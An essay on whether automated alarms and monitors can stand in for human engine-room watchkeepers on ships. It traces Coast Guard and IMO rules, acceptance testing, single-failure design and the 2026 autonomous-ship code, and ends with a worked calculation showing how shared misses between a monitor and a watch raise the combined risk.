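# Whether automated monitoring can replace human watchkeepers when the monitors can fail

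## What a watch does and how machines take it over

A watch is a period of duty in which a named person observes a system and must act if something goes wrong. On merchant ships, engineers traditionally took turns keeping watch in the engine room, day and night, whenever the ship was at sea. Since the 1960s, owners have replaced part of this work with monitors, equipment that observes the machinery and raises an alarm, or acts, when it detects a fault. On a ship with a periodically unattended machinery space, the engineers leave the engine room empty for hours at a time, and alarms call one of them back.

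Regulators accept this provided the ship is as safe as it would be with people on watch. The comparison depends on how often the equipment fails, how often people on watch fail, and whether both tend to fail on the same events. The same question now arises for AI agents, trained software that carries out tasks by running commands or changing files, because the companies that run them use other software for part of the checking.

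### The jobs of the watch

*Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1969), a U.S. Coast Guard advisory circular (NVIC 1-69) that helped end the old watch arrangement, describes how it worked. A steamship of the time had three people on each watch. A fireman, or watertender, looked after the boiler. An oiler recorded readings, walked round the machinery and helped where needed. A licensed engineer ran the watch, worked the throttle, and did or supervised small repairs. US law requires most seagoing merchant ships over 100 tons to run three watches (U.S. Coast Guard, *General Guidance on Multi-Service Certification of OSVs*, 2001), so a three-person watch takes nine people.

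According to the 1969 circular, all three also served as detectors of fire, flooding and failing machinery, using sight, sound, smell and "engineering judgement or intuition".

A watch involves six kinds of work: reading instruments; noticing what no instrument measures, such as a smell of hot oil, a drip or a bearing that sounds wrong; working out what a symptom means; acting on it; patrolling; and routine maintenance, such as cleaning strainers and filling the tank that holds the day's fuel. In practice these overlapped, so an oiler who walked over to read a gauge also smelled the air around it. A remote gauge provides the reading without the walk, which removes that chance to notice a problem.

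### From three people to none

Rising crew costs started the change. The *William G. Mather*, a Great Lakes steamer whose boiler the Bailey Meter Company automated in 1964, was the first steamship the Coast Guard allowed to sail with fewer people after automation, according to *Machinery Space Automation and the History of Coast Guard Testing Requirements* (Guild and Peter, 2020). *Puget Sound Tug And Barge Converts To Pilot Controlled Tugs* (Keenholts, 1969) reported that towboat owners and unions in the Pacific Northwest had agreed in 1968 to smaller crews on suitably equipped vessels, and that several already ran with nobody in the engine room.

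The U.S. Coast Guard's NVIC 1-69 sets out three stages by which automation would shrink a steamship's watch. The first removes the fireman, once the boiler regulates its own water, fuel and air. The second removes the oiler, once the throttle moves to the pilothouse and the engineer can see and control everything from one place. The third removes the engineer, once the ship has an extensive alarm system, duplicate pumps that start by themselves, and detectors for fire and flooding. The Coast Guard called the third stage a "total substitution of machinery for human intelligence" and warned that reliability and maintenance would now need evaluating. It recognised only the last two stages for diesel ships.

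In 1970, the United States passed the circular to the United Nations' shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) followed. Binding international rules came in September 1984 as amendments to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the U.S. Coast Guard reprinted them for its inspectors in *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery; Supplemental Guidance on* (1984).

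American law followed in May 1988, when the Coast Guard issued a rule on automating vital systems, meaning those essential to the safety of the ship and the people aboard. In the preamble to *Vital System Automation; Final Rule* (Federal Register, 1988), it wrote that owners install most automation by choice, to cut crews and running costs, and that the savings over a ship's life usually exceed the price of the equipment. It also assumed that any automated equipment can fail catastrophically, however well people design, build or operate it. It had reason to assume this, because its records for 1985 and 1986 held at least 78 accidents involving automation on US ships, with known damage of at least $3.2 million. That count doesn't by itself show whether automation fails more often than a watch does.

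### One fault, from the sensor to the cabin

Lubrication is an example of how the equipment is meant to work. A pump forces oil into an engine's bearings, and if the supply fails, the engine can quickly wreck itself. Suppose the running oil pump on a large diesel starts to fail at three in the morning, with nobody in the engine room.

A sensor registers the falling pressure. When the pressure drops below a set value, an alarm lights up and sounds in the engineering control centre, where the engineers monitor and control the plant. A broken wire should also set off the alarm, because the U.S. Coast Guard asked in 1969 for alarm circuits that respond when they open. This is a small example of failsafe design, in which failing equipment goes into a preset condition that does the least harm.

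The controls then start a standby pump, which may get the engine running normally again but leaves the ship without a spare. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vital System Automation* (1988), which is now in force, requires that the changeover itself set off an alarm.

If the standby pump doesn't restore the pressure, a safety trip stops the engine, and the US rules forbid overriding this trip. A stopped engine leaves the ship without propulsion, which near rocks or traffic may be worse than a damaged bearing. For that reason the Coast Guard reserves automatic trips for faults that threaten serious damage, breakdown, fire or explosion, and bars a trip that would stop the ship's propulsion where limiting the machine is a safe alternative. Steam turbines take longer than diesels to coast to a halt, so they must also carry an emergency oil supply that lasts until they stop.

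Meanwhile the alarm repeats in the engineers' accommodation. The SOLAS text in the 1984 guidance provides for a selector switch, so that the alarm always reaches at least one engineer's cabin. The engineer gets up, goes to the control centre and acknowledges the alarm. A separate assistance-needed alarm sounds if nobody acknowledges the first one in the time an engineer would need to get there, or if the alarm system loses its normal power. None of these documents gives that time in minutes. The 1969 wording is a "reasonable period", and the SOLAS wording is "a limited time".

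The 1988 rulemaking shows how a single failure can break such a chain of alarms in more than one place. The Coast Guard's draft would have let the assistance-needed alarm double as the ordinary call to the engineers' cabins. According to the Federal Register, the Coast Guard dropped the option after a commenter objected that if this one alarm failed, the engineers would not learn of the fault or of their colleague's failure to answer it.

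After complaints about expense and practicality, however, it dropped a general requirement for separate sensors and kept the requirement only for the control of propeller speed, pitch and direction. Control, safety and alarm systems must still be independent, meaning that each works when another has failed. But that rule allows one oil-pressure sensor to feed all of them, and a sensor stuck at a normal reading could prevent the alarm, the standby pump and the trip from activating. Shipbuilders may exceed this minimum.

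### What the chain replaces and what it leaves

| Job of the watch | What the automated plant supplies | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading instruments | Constant comparison of measured values with set limits | Judging slow changes inside the limits |
| Noticing the unmeasured | Detectors for smoke, fire, bilge water, vibration and fuel leaks | Anything for which nobody installed a detector |
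| Diagnosing | The name of the item in alarm | Finding the cause |
| Acting | A few programmed responses, such as starting a pump or stopping an engine | Repairs, and running the plant by hand |
| Patrolling | Partial cover through the detectors above | Daily rounds |
| Maintenance | None, and more equipment to look after | All of it |

Noticing is difficult to automate. In its 1969 list of alarms, the U.S. Coast Guard marked several as necessary only when nobody attended the machinery, including those for excessive vibration, smoke from the boiler, high water in the bilge (the lowest part of the hull, where leaks collect) and a bilge pump that runs too often. These are roughly the things a person on rounds would have felt, smelled or seen. But a list of alarms is finite, and somebody has to think of each item beforehand. By 1988 large ships had between 1,000 and 2,000 monitoring points,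 and the Coast Guard noted that even an engineer on duty may have little other information, since an enclosed control room partly or wholly isolates the engineer from the machinery.

Patrolling and maintenance stay with people. In the 1969 circular, "unattended" meant unattended for hours at a time, with staff routinely present during the normal working day. Before leaving, the engineers were to check that loose gear was secured, standby machines were ready, fire and flooding hazards were low and everything was running properly. The present rules require them to complete and log such a checklist. Taking people off watch may increase the need for maintenance. The Coast Guard gave three reasons in 1988: fewer people to do the work, more and more complicated equipment, and a crew that depends on that equipment.

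### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real fault that it doesn't detect, and a false alarm is an alarm that it raises when nothing needs attention. Both terms also apply to people, who can overlook a gauge or run to investigate a noise that turns out to be nothing.

In the 1988 rulemaking, the Coast Guard withdrew a proposal to require automatic bilge pumps in unattended spaces after agreeing with a commenter that the pumps could cause alarms to miss a leak. Such a pump can remove water from a leaking pipe as fast as it arrives. The water then never reaches the high-level alarm, and the pump never runs long enough to set off the alarm for excessive running, so nobody learns of the leak even though every device works as designed.

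False alarms come from ordinary events that resemble faults. When a ship rolls, the water in its boiler sloshes, and a level sensor may briefly register a dangerous shortage. NVIC 1-69 permits a delay before the low-water cut-off acts, normally no longer than a quarter of the ship's roll period, or about three to five seconds. The delay prevents false alarms from sloshing, but it also gives a real shortage a few more seconds to develop.

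Alarm set points involve the same trade-off. An oil-pressure alarm with a higher threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. With a given sensor, the designer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Reducing both requires better information, such as a reading from another sensor or a report from a person who goes to look.

### Three staffing levels

US rules distinguish three degrees of attendance. In a fully attended plant, people supervise all the machinery directly and by hand. If automation replaces engine-room staff, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the ship to be as safe as it would be with a fully attended plant, in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring.

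A minimally attended plant has central remote control and monitoring but can't safely be left unattended, so an engineer in the control centre watches it, starts programmed sequences and acts in an emergency. If the engineer stops acknowledging an alarm, it sounds on the bridge in case the engineer has collapsed or fallen asleep.

A periodically unattended plant regulates and monitors itself well enough that the engineers can leave it for a time. Its equipment must act automatically until the crew can take over. Under a separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations (1987), the master still decides when a continuous watch is necessary.

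The U.S. Coast Guard's 2001 guidance for offshore supply vessels, the ships that serve oil and gas platforms, gives crew numbers for these levels. A plant with little or no automation needs at least a licensed engineer and an oiler on each watch, or six people on a ship with three watches. A minimally attended plant typically needs one licensed engineer per watch, or three people on the same ship. For a periodically unattended plant, the starting point is a chief engineer and one assistant in total. These are guidelines for small ships. The Coast Guard deliberately set no numbers in the 1988 rule, because the 1969 circular had led people to believe that buying particular equipment guaranteed them a particular crew.

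### The argument for cutting the watch

The case for leaving the engine room empty rests on four premises:

1. The monitor detects what the watch detected.
2. Someone can respond in time.
3. The equipment has proved itself and stays reliable.
4. The remaining crew can do all the other work, including in emergencies.

If all four hold, the ship is as safe as it was with a full watch, and the owner saves the wages.

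The claim about detection is comparative, so a monitor doesn't have to be perfect to meet it. A watchkeeper's attention lapses on a long, quiet watch, a problem that a pressure switch doesn't have. But equal numbers of misses wouldn't show that the two are equally good, because a monitor that catches every pressure drop but no strange smells misses different faults from a tired oiler, and some faults do far more harm than others.

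The Coast Guard calculates response time for flooding by adding the time needed to detect the water, for the crew to respond and to work the valves. The total must be shorter than the time the water takes to put the controls out of reach. Automatic action can give the crew more time, so an engineer may have hours to respond when a standby oil pump starts, but very little time in a fire.

The law requires a ship to pass trials before its crew is reduced, but the equipment also has to stay reliable afterwards, and the ship can still deteriorate over twenty years of salt, vibration and postponed repairs. The case for the equipment therefore depends on the claim about the remaining crew, because the same few people maintain the alarms and answer them.

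The Coast Guard also simplifies the problem by evaluating a design against one failure at a time, along with its consequences, because it considers combinations of failures too numerous to work through and relatively improbable. This seems fair for two pumps with nothing in common, but it is harder to defend for an alarm and the engineer it is supposed to wake, because an engineer asleep in the cabin has no other way to know that the oil pressure is falling.

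## What the acceptance tests for unattended machinery show

A US shipowner who wants fewer engineers has to convince the Coast Guard's Officer in Charge, Marine Inspection, who issues the certificate that sets the crew size. The officer looks at plans, a written failure analysis, a series of acceptance tests and a trial period in service. An acceptance test is a witnessed check that equipment meets its specification, held before anyone relies on it. The tests cover the equipment in great detail but barely address the crew, although the legal standard covers both.

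### Comparing a ship with itself

The equivalence standard compares the automated ship with the same ship under a full watch. This spares the Coast Guard from deciding how safe a ship ought to be in absolute terms. It also creates a problem of proof, because the fully attended twin doesn't exist. Nobody can count its accidents, and the rules give no accident rate for either ship. In place of a measurement, the Code of Federal Regulations lists five things on which acceptance depends:

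1. The automated systems are capable of the work.
2. People, equipment and systems together keep the ship, everyone aboard and the environment safe in all sailing conditions.
3. The crew can carry out every operation, including emergencies such as a fire or a failure of the control or monitoring system.
4. A planned maintenance programme covers upkeep, inspection and testing.
5. The automation has shown itself reliable in an initial trial period and stays reliable afterwards.

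The third condition is the demanding one, because a reduced crew must still be able to run the ship after losing the equipment that justified the reduction. The fourth is looser than it sounds. The Coast Guard used to approve each maintenance programme, but in 1988 it decided to leave the contents to the operator and judge the programme by its results, according to the Federal Register. The operator still needs repair manuals and checklists, and the programme has to be running before the trial period ends.

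SOLAS, the international treaty, sets the same standard in regulation 46 of chapter II-1. DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces* quotes the text; DNV is a classification society, a private body that surveys ships against technical rules. The regulation requires the ship to be as safe as one with people in its machinery spaces. It also requires measures to ensure that the equipment works reliably, regular inspections and routine tests, and documents showing that the ship is fit to run with its machinery spaces unattended. The government whose flag the ship flies, which the regulation calls "the Administration", judges whether the ship meets these requirements.

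Governments can accept very different amounts of evidence under the same sentence of SOLAS. A commenter on the draft of the 1988 rule told the Coast Guard that some foreign flag states set crew size based on the builder's sea trials, while the United States wanted months of service first.

### Planning for the first failure

The design rules assume that equipment will fail, and most of them deal with what happens when it does. Every automatic control, remote control, safety control and alarm system must be failsafe. The Code of Federal Regulations gives typical failsafe states: a burner valve closes, a cooling-water valve opens or stays where it is, an alarm system sounds, and the propeller's speed control holds its last setting.

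The least harmful state depends on the ship. In the Federal Register, the Coast Guard gave the example of an overheating engine. Shutting it down may be safe on a ship with two engines, but would remove all propulsion on a ship with one, where reducing power without stopping the engine would probably be better. Fuel-tank valves are a harder case because they should close in a fire and stay open at any other time. The Coast Guard resolved this by requiring valves that either close on failure or have stored energy to close them.

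Holding the propeller's last setting is also a compromise. It keeps the ship moving until somebody takes manual control or stops the engine by hand, but it relies on somebody doing so in time. SOLAS introduced this requirement, which went beyond earlier US practice. Failures of propulsion control accounted for $1.3 million of the automation damage the Coast Guard recorded for 1985 and 1986, which gave it reason to want the requirement.

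The core design rules are in a short subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reliability and Safety Criteria, All Automated Vital Systems*. Under its single-failure rule, a single failure in a control, alarm or instrument system, along with its logical consequences, must not prevent a vital system from continuing or resuming operation. The Coast Guard reasoned in 1988 that a local fire or flood also counts as a single event, because it can disable the automation or make it inaccessible.

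Independent systems support this rule, but they don't always need separate hardware. Two systems may share a data line or a backup power supply if the owner can show that each still works when the other fails. The manual stop for the propulsion machinery, however, must be physically separate from everything else. The Coast Guard added this requirement after a commenter on the draft rule reported that a computer malfunction had once made a shutdown fail.

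Controls and alarms need two independent sources of power. If the normal source fails, an alarm must sound in the machinery spaces. The draft rule required an alarm for the loss of either source, but the Coast Guard dropped the one for the backup, partly because emergency supplies already have an indicator and a test switch. These are a fair substitute where somebody looks at the indicator, but in an unattended engine room a failed backup can go unnoticed until the next round.

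When a generator fails on a ship with an unattended plant, the plant must restore main power within 30 seconds without using the emergency generator. A commenter asked for 45 seconds, to match the rules of the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society. The Coast Guard refused, saying that current designs readily met the 30-second limit.

Another rule requires a monitor that has found one fault to keep checking for others. Commenters wanted the Coast Guard to allow equipment that scans its measuring points in turn. The Coast Guard agreed, provided the scan is fast enough to equal manual monitoring, but it didn't say how fast that is.

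### Writing down what could fail

For complex systems, the owner submits a qualitative failure analysis, which contains no failure rates. For each plausible failure, the analyst records the cause, the effect, how the crew would find out, what they could do about it, and which test would confirm these answers. The analysis normally goes no deeper than replaceable units, such as a power supply or an actuator, although one commenter pointed out that failures happen in the components inside them.

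The Coast Guard's draft rule was more rigorous. It named a guide to the reliability analysis of protection systems in nuclear power stations as the main standard, and required an approved analysis for all vital automation. Commenters objected that people in shipping didn't know the nuclear guide and that using it could be prohibitively expensive. Others thought failure analysis was open to abuse as the main test of a design, and unnecessarily costly for simple systems on small ships. The final rule kept the analysis for propulsion controls, safety controls, automatic power management, microprocessor hardware, and systems that have to be independent but share parts, plus anything else the Coast Guard considers hazardous. Under that rule, owners submit the analysis for information rather than approval.

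Microprocessors are on the list because, in the Coast Guard's experience, they tend to fail in unpredictable ways. A relay usually sticks open or closed, and a reviewer can trace both cases on a drawing, but a faulty processor may do something that can't be predicted from one. The Coast Guard called traditional plan review "impractical and ineffective" for such systems. The rule names only the microprocessor hardware, but reviewers examine the program through logic diagrams, a description of its programmable features and its behaviour under test.

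### Breaking things on purpose

Design verification tests check the finished installation against the rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design verification testing* bases them on the failure analysis, the functions the equipment has to perform and the yearly tests that will follow. They take place immediately after installation or before the ship gets its first certificate. Under the Code's *General* section on testing, the Coast Guard approves the procedure beforehand and watches people chosen by the owner carry out the tests.

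The procedure is a checklist in which each step gives the state of the equipment, the instruments needed, the safety precautions, the alarm settings, the action and the expected result. The expected result is written down before the test, so the test can prove the analysis wrong.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Test procedure details* prohibits testers from faking a fault condition by misadjusting the equipment, feeding in artificial signals, changing the wiring or tampering with the system. In a test for high water in the bilge, for instance, water should reach the sensor. If a test would damage equipment or endanger people, testers may instead apply a synthetic signal or condition at the sensor, using periodically calibrated instruments.

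The Coast Guard Marine Safety Center's *MSC Guidelines for Design Verification Test Procedures* (2011) add that a test should fail only the component in question, so cutting power to a whole cabinet is not a valid test of one part inside it. A tester can pull a fuse to simulate the failure of a controller's power supply, but not of its processor, because the power supply would still be live in a real processor failure. The procedure assumes a ship under way on automatic control from the pilothouse, with the normal number of people in the engine room.

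The Marine Safety Center's sample test shows how far one fault can spread. The tester pulls out a single module that carries signals to and from the controls of the starboard boiler. The expected results are these:

- Readings that came through the module freeze at their last value, and the system marks them as bad.
- The fuel valve loses its signal and drops to its minimum, so the boiler goes to low fire and an alarm sounds.
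- The steam-flow signal disappears, and the automatic control of the boiler's water level can no longer be trusted.
- The valve that controls the temperature of the superheated steam falls open.

For each effect on the boiler, the sheet lists a manual alternative, such as a bypass station or a handwheel on the valve. The tester then puts the module back and checks that everything returns to normal. This is a convincing test of the equipment, but somebody has to be there to use the manual alternatives quickly, because without the module the boiler has no reliable automatic control of its water.

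### One sensor, two ways to fail

The US minimum allows the same oil-pressure sensor on a large diesel engine to feed the alarm, the standby pump and the trip that stops the engine.

First, suppose the pressure sensor's wire breaks. The signal vanishes, which the alarm system should recognise as a failure, and the alarm sounds. A propulsion trip's failsafe state is typically to leave things as they are and raise an alarm, so the engine keeps running. An engineer comes down and checks the pressure at the engine, where the rules require a place to attach a gauge but not a permanent gauge. The single-failure rule has worked as intended, because the crew knew about the failure and the ship kept moving. The failure analysis should have predicted this sequence, and the design verification test can confirm it by disconnecting only that sensor.

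The testers also have to show that low pressure sets off the alarm and the trip. Starving a running engine of oil could wreck it, so the exception for dangerous tests would apply. They can instead use a calibrated device to apply a falling pressure to the sensor. This tests the sensor, the wiring, the alarm and the trip together, but it could miss a blockage in the small pipe that brings oil to the sensor.

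Suppose instead that the sensor sticks at a normal reading. The signal continues, so no alarm sounds, and the engine runs well because nothing is wrong with the oil. The next periodic test should reveal the fault, but that test normally comes once a year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Periodic safety tests*. If the crew doesn't test the sensor in between, the fault can go unnoticed for months. If the oil pump fails during that time, no alarm sounds, the standby pump doesn't start and the engine doesn't trip.

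Read strictly, the single-failure rule doesn't cover this case, because two failures are needed to hurt anyone. Ignoring combinations of failures as improbable makes sense when both must happen in the same hour, but much less sense when the first can go undetected until the second happens. The rule leaves it to the analyst to catch this. A careful analyst would, because the analysis has to state how the crew detects each failure, and "at the next annual test" is a poor answer.

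The obvious fix is a second sensor. DNV's test list includes standby starts triggered by a sensor that is independent of the alarm and shutdown functions. A stuck alarm sensor then wouldn't prevent the standby pump from starting, and the changeover alarm would alert the crew.

### Full crew first

Even after the design has passed its tests, *Automated vessels* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a new ship to carry enough people for a continuous watch until its automation has proved reliable. One commenter on the draft rule wanted the builder's sea trials to count as that proof, to help US ships compete with foreign ones. The Coast Guard rejected this and asked for a period of ordinary service after the initial testing and debugging, typically six months for the first ship of a class and less for later ships with no major changes.

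The Coast Guard had found that some US ships needed longer trial periods because the first one revealed unsafe or unreliable automation. Those systems had already been through the builder's trials, so the months at sea were revealing faults that the earlier tests had missed. The Coast Guard also found that the period exposed problems in how the crew organised its work, handled emergencies and kept up with maintenance.

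However, the trial ship carries a crew large enough for a continuous watch, so it has more people for repairs and emergencies than it will have later. That is the responsible way to run a trial, and a ship that performs poorly even then has plainly failed. A good result shows that the equipment is reliable, but whether the smaller crew will manage is still partly a prediction.

The second safeguard lets the Coast Guard reverse a crew reduction. If equipment proves unsafe or unreliable, the owner must repair or replace it, or the Coast Guard will change the crew to compensate. One commenter wanted to delete the part about crews because it made a ship's economics unpredictable. The Coast Guard kept it because automation can deteriorate after the trial and an ageing ship can need more maintenance. According to the Federal Register, the Coast Guard had already used both remedies.

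The last safeguard prohibits changes to the logic of a programmable control or alarm system after design verification, unless the Officer in Charge, Marine Inspection, approves them. Four commenters worried that this would stop engineers from tuning their machinery. The Coast Guard replied that engineers could still adjust settings within the safe range of the equipment, but that a change of logic can amount to a redesign of the approved system. Without this rule, a ship might be running a different program from the one that produced the six months of evidence.

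### What a pass leaves open

A ship that passes has met its specification when tested and then run acceptably for some months. This is valuable evidence, but for several reasons it doesn't show that automated monitoring is equivalent to human watchkeepers.

The first gap is a lack of numbers. The failure analysis is qualitative, so it can establish that a failed pump has a backup but not how often both will fail. Nobody has recorded how often a human crew misses problems either. An inspector who accepts equivalence is therefore making a professional judgement that the automated arrangement is about as good as a crew. That judgement may usually be right, but the tests can't show whether it is.

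The Coast Guard's forecast shows that the figures were rough. It estimated that the 1988 rules would prevent at least $1.6 million of damage a year, which equals the average yearly total of known damage from automation accidents in its 1985 and 1986 records.

Automation must be able to run indefinitely under ship motion, vibration, heat, unsteady voltage and humidity of up to 95%. The designer or manufacturer certifies in writing that it can, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires no plan review, shipboard test or independent test of that claim. Four commenters called this inadequate. The Coast Guard answered that nearly all the ships concerned belong to a classification society whose standards already require the manufacturer to test the equipment, so more testing would be duplication. That seems reasonable for those ships. For the occasional ship outside the system, the Coast Guard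 relied on the accountability of the people who design, build, own and operate it.

Classification societies also test the engine room with nobody in it before they certify it for unattended operation. This sea trial commonly lasts four to six hours, compared with the Coast Guard's typical six months, or nearly 4,400 calendar hours. A trial of a few hours can reveal a badly set alarm or a standby pump that doesn't start. An inspector can learn very little from it about a fault that occurs once a year, and nothing about corrosion or neglected maintenance.

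The yearly tests should catch decay of that kind. They cover fire and flooding systems, propulsion, manoeuvring, electric power and emergency communications, but DNV acknowledges that a surveyor can't test every sensor and alarm at an annual survey. The surveyor decides what to try from the crew's own test records, so the inspection depends on records kept by the few people whose workload the alarms reduced. DNV also found that practice differed between ships, because only one of its two older schemes required an approved test plan.

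Those records can be poor. Maritime Reporter's *Machinery Space Automation* (2020), written by consultants whom ship managers hire to help with the Coast Guard's periodic tests, lists the faults they commonly find: wrongly worded procedures, parts of the test left undone, and engineers who don't follow the approved steps. The article gives no counts, and the consultants presumably see more than their share of troubled ships. Still, these are faults in the testing itself, and a signed checklist would not reveal the last two.

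The tests also deliberately do not assess the crew. One commenter on the draft rule suggested that the inspector pick a crew member at random to run the yearly test, which would have shown whether the crew knew the ship. The Coast Guard declined because the tests "are intended to evaluate the equipment, not the capabilities of the crew". Maritime Reporter notes that an owner can bring in an outside contractor to run the entire test. Evidence for the third of the five conditions, that the crew can cope when the automation fails, therefore comes mostly from the trial period and the engineers' licences.

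DNV requires a test in which the surveyor has the crew shut down a running generator and watches the standby start and connect itself. On a ship that normally runs on one generator, this causes a blackout. DNV's *New procedure for the testing of standby generators* reports from long experience of surveys that restarting the machinery after a blackout is often a problem. The causes it names include wrong settings, dead batteries, faulty backup power units and crews unfamiliar with the procedure. These ships had presumably all passed their acceptance tests when new. A good yearly test would find the first three causes, which are equipment faults, but equipment tests aren't designed to check whether the crew knows the procedure.

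### From empty engine rooms to autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted a successor to the equivalence standard, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction. Its preamble states that earlier IMO rules assumed a minimum crew on board. The code aims for the levels of safety and security "expected of a conventional ship".

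That phrase changes the baseline. Under the engine-room rules, the baseline is the same ship with a full watch. A conventional ship may already have an unattended engine room, since the code states that enhanced automation alone doesn't make a ship autonomous. If earlier crew cuts reduced safety and nobody measured the loss, the new baseline would include that loss.

Much of the code's vocabulary has precursors in engine-room practice. A "fallback state" is a predefined condition that the ship enters when it can't stay within its stated operating limits, much as a valve goes to its failsafe position. Verification means testing that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development. Validation means showing that it is dependable and safe in real operations, including abnormal and adverse conditions. The US rules divide the work in roughly the same way between design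 verification and the trial period. Before an autonomous ship gets its certificate, surveyors inspect and test its functions and its connection to any control centre ashore.

The code also defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, so software may supervise. But the code still requires human oversight and control, and the master stays responsible for the ship even when ashore.

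All this is voluntary for now. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, and MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* describes the plan for a binding version, which is to be adopted by 1 July 2030, after a period of gathering experience, and enter into force on 1 January 2032. The person then chairing the responsible IMO committee had already told US government auditors that the date for mandatory rules was uncertain.

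*Approaches to Autonomous Ship Regulation* (Von Ah, 2025), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, is the source of those auditors' findings. Some countries are reducing crews step by step. One Norwegian shipowner reported that the authorities had let it cut its crew from five to three after successful tests without a safety incident. The US Coast Guard has less freedom to allow smaller crews, because various statutes set minimum crews and it can waive them only in a narrow pilot programme for recovering rockets at sea. Since 2024 its local commanders have received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology.

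Coast Guard officials told the auditors that they haven't yet evaluated enough data and examples of the new technology to fit it into the rules. They thought this might be because the technology is too new or because companies are keeping their design standards secret. They also pointed to the minimum-crew laws. A company that has to pay for a full crew anyway has little reason to test a ship that could sail without one.

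## Calculating the risk when the monitor and the watchkeeper can both miss

Acceptance tests don't measure the miss rate of either the equipment or the people it replaces. A calculation with invented rates can still show which quantities determine whether cutting the crew is safe, and how much testing it would take to measure them.

### One engine room, staffed three ways

Suppose a ship's machinery develops ten faults a year that need action. The ship is imaginary, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy:

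- A watch without a monitor misses 5% of the faults.
- A monitor misses 2% of them.
- A watch working beside the monitor misses half of what the monitor misses, so the two together miss 1%.
- The response to a detected fault fails 0.5% of the time with a watch present, and 1% of the time if an engineer has to come from the cabin.

A loss is a fault that nobody detects, or one that the crew learns of but fails to deal with. The expected number a year is therefore:

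losses = faults × [miss rate + (1 − miss rate) × response failure rate]

| Arrangement | Missed faults a year | Failed responses a year | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch alone | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Monitor alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Monitor and watch | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Over twenty years that comes to about eleven losses with the watch alone, six with the monitor alone and three with both.

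Replacing the old watch with the monitor cuts losses by almost half, to 0.30 a year, but removing the watch from a ship that already has both doubles losses to the same figure. Whether the monitor is judged safe enough therefore depends on the arrangement it is compared with. US law compares it with a fully attended plant, and this monitor easily passes that test. It would fail if the law required the ship to be as safe as it would be with both the same alarms and a watch.

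The baseline also determines how many faults the monitor can miss. It can miss up to about 4.5% and still match the old watch, but only 0.5% if it has to match a watch and monitor together.

The fair comparison depends on what the owner would otherwise do. If the owner wouldn't fit the monitor without the saving in wages, the realistic alternative is the old watch. If the ship would carry the alarms anyway, the decision is only about the watch, and the relevant change is from 0.15 to 0.30. Where humans often fail, a less dependable machine can still be an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that surgery is quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable robot surgeon would often reduce the risk.

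About a third of the extra loss from removing the watch comes from worse responses, which better sensors wouldn't fix. The table also counts a seized pump and an engine-room fire equally, as one loss each. A proper comparison would weight each kind of fault by the harm it does. If the monitor missed few faults but most of them were fires, it could be the worse choice despite fewer losses in total.

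### When both miss the same fault

Somebody who knew only the two separate miss rates, 2% and 5%, might multiply them and conclude that the monitor and the watch together miss 0.1% of faults. The true figure on this ship is 1%, ten times as many. Multiplying is correct only if the misses are statistically independent, meaning that the watch is no more likely to miss a fault because the monitor missed it. The general formula is:

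P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(watch misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much more often the monitor and the watchkeeper miss the same fault than they would if their misses were independent. Here it is the 1% joint miss rate minus the 0.1% expected under independence. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, or nine-tenths of the joint misses.

A monitor and a watchkeeper share no wiring and fully satisfy the Coast Guard's design rules for independence, but their misses can still be statistically dependent. For example, both can miss a crack in a fuel pipe that gives no sign until the pipe bursts.

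The value of keeping the watch depends heavily on the overlap. With the other figures unchanged, the same ship gives these results:

| Share of the monitor's misses that the watch also misses | Losses a year with both | Effect of removing the watch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (statistical independence) | 0.06 | Five times the losses |
| 50% | 0.15 | Twice the losses |
| 100% | 0.25 | A fifth more losses |

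Shared failure therefore makes the combination less safe than multiplying the two miss rates would imply, but it also weakens the case for paying for a watch. An owner who says that the engineers would have missed the same faults anyway has a legitimate argument if there is evidence of the overlap. Even with complete overlap, the watch still reduces the risk somewhat through its better response. The table also keeps the watch's overall miss rate at 5%, but experiments are needed to test whether people become less attentive with a monitor beside them.

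### Why separately made checks fail together

Much of the theory comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is expensive, and its gain in reliability depends on the versions rarely being wrong at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even teams that never speak to each other can't be expected to meet that condition.

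Their model gives every input a difficulty, written θ, which is the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose version would fail on that input. Suppose a customer picks two programmers at random. On an input of difficulty θ, both versions fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the inputs that come up in use gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

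The first term is the probability we would get by multiplying, and the variance of the difficulty is the excess over it. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only when every input that occurs is equally hard. So if the difficulty varies across those inputs, versions written by separate teams will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to people on watch. Suppose that 90% of faults are easy and each watchkeeper misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each watchkeeper misses 41% of them. Each then misses 5% of faults overall. Two watchkeepers who never confer would miss the same fault 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. This is because a fault that one of them misses is probably a hard one, which the other is also more likely to miss.

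Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods and showed that mixing methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Each input now has two difficulties, one for each method, and the probability that both versions fail exceeds the probability under independence by the covariance between these difficulties. The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

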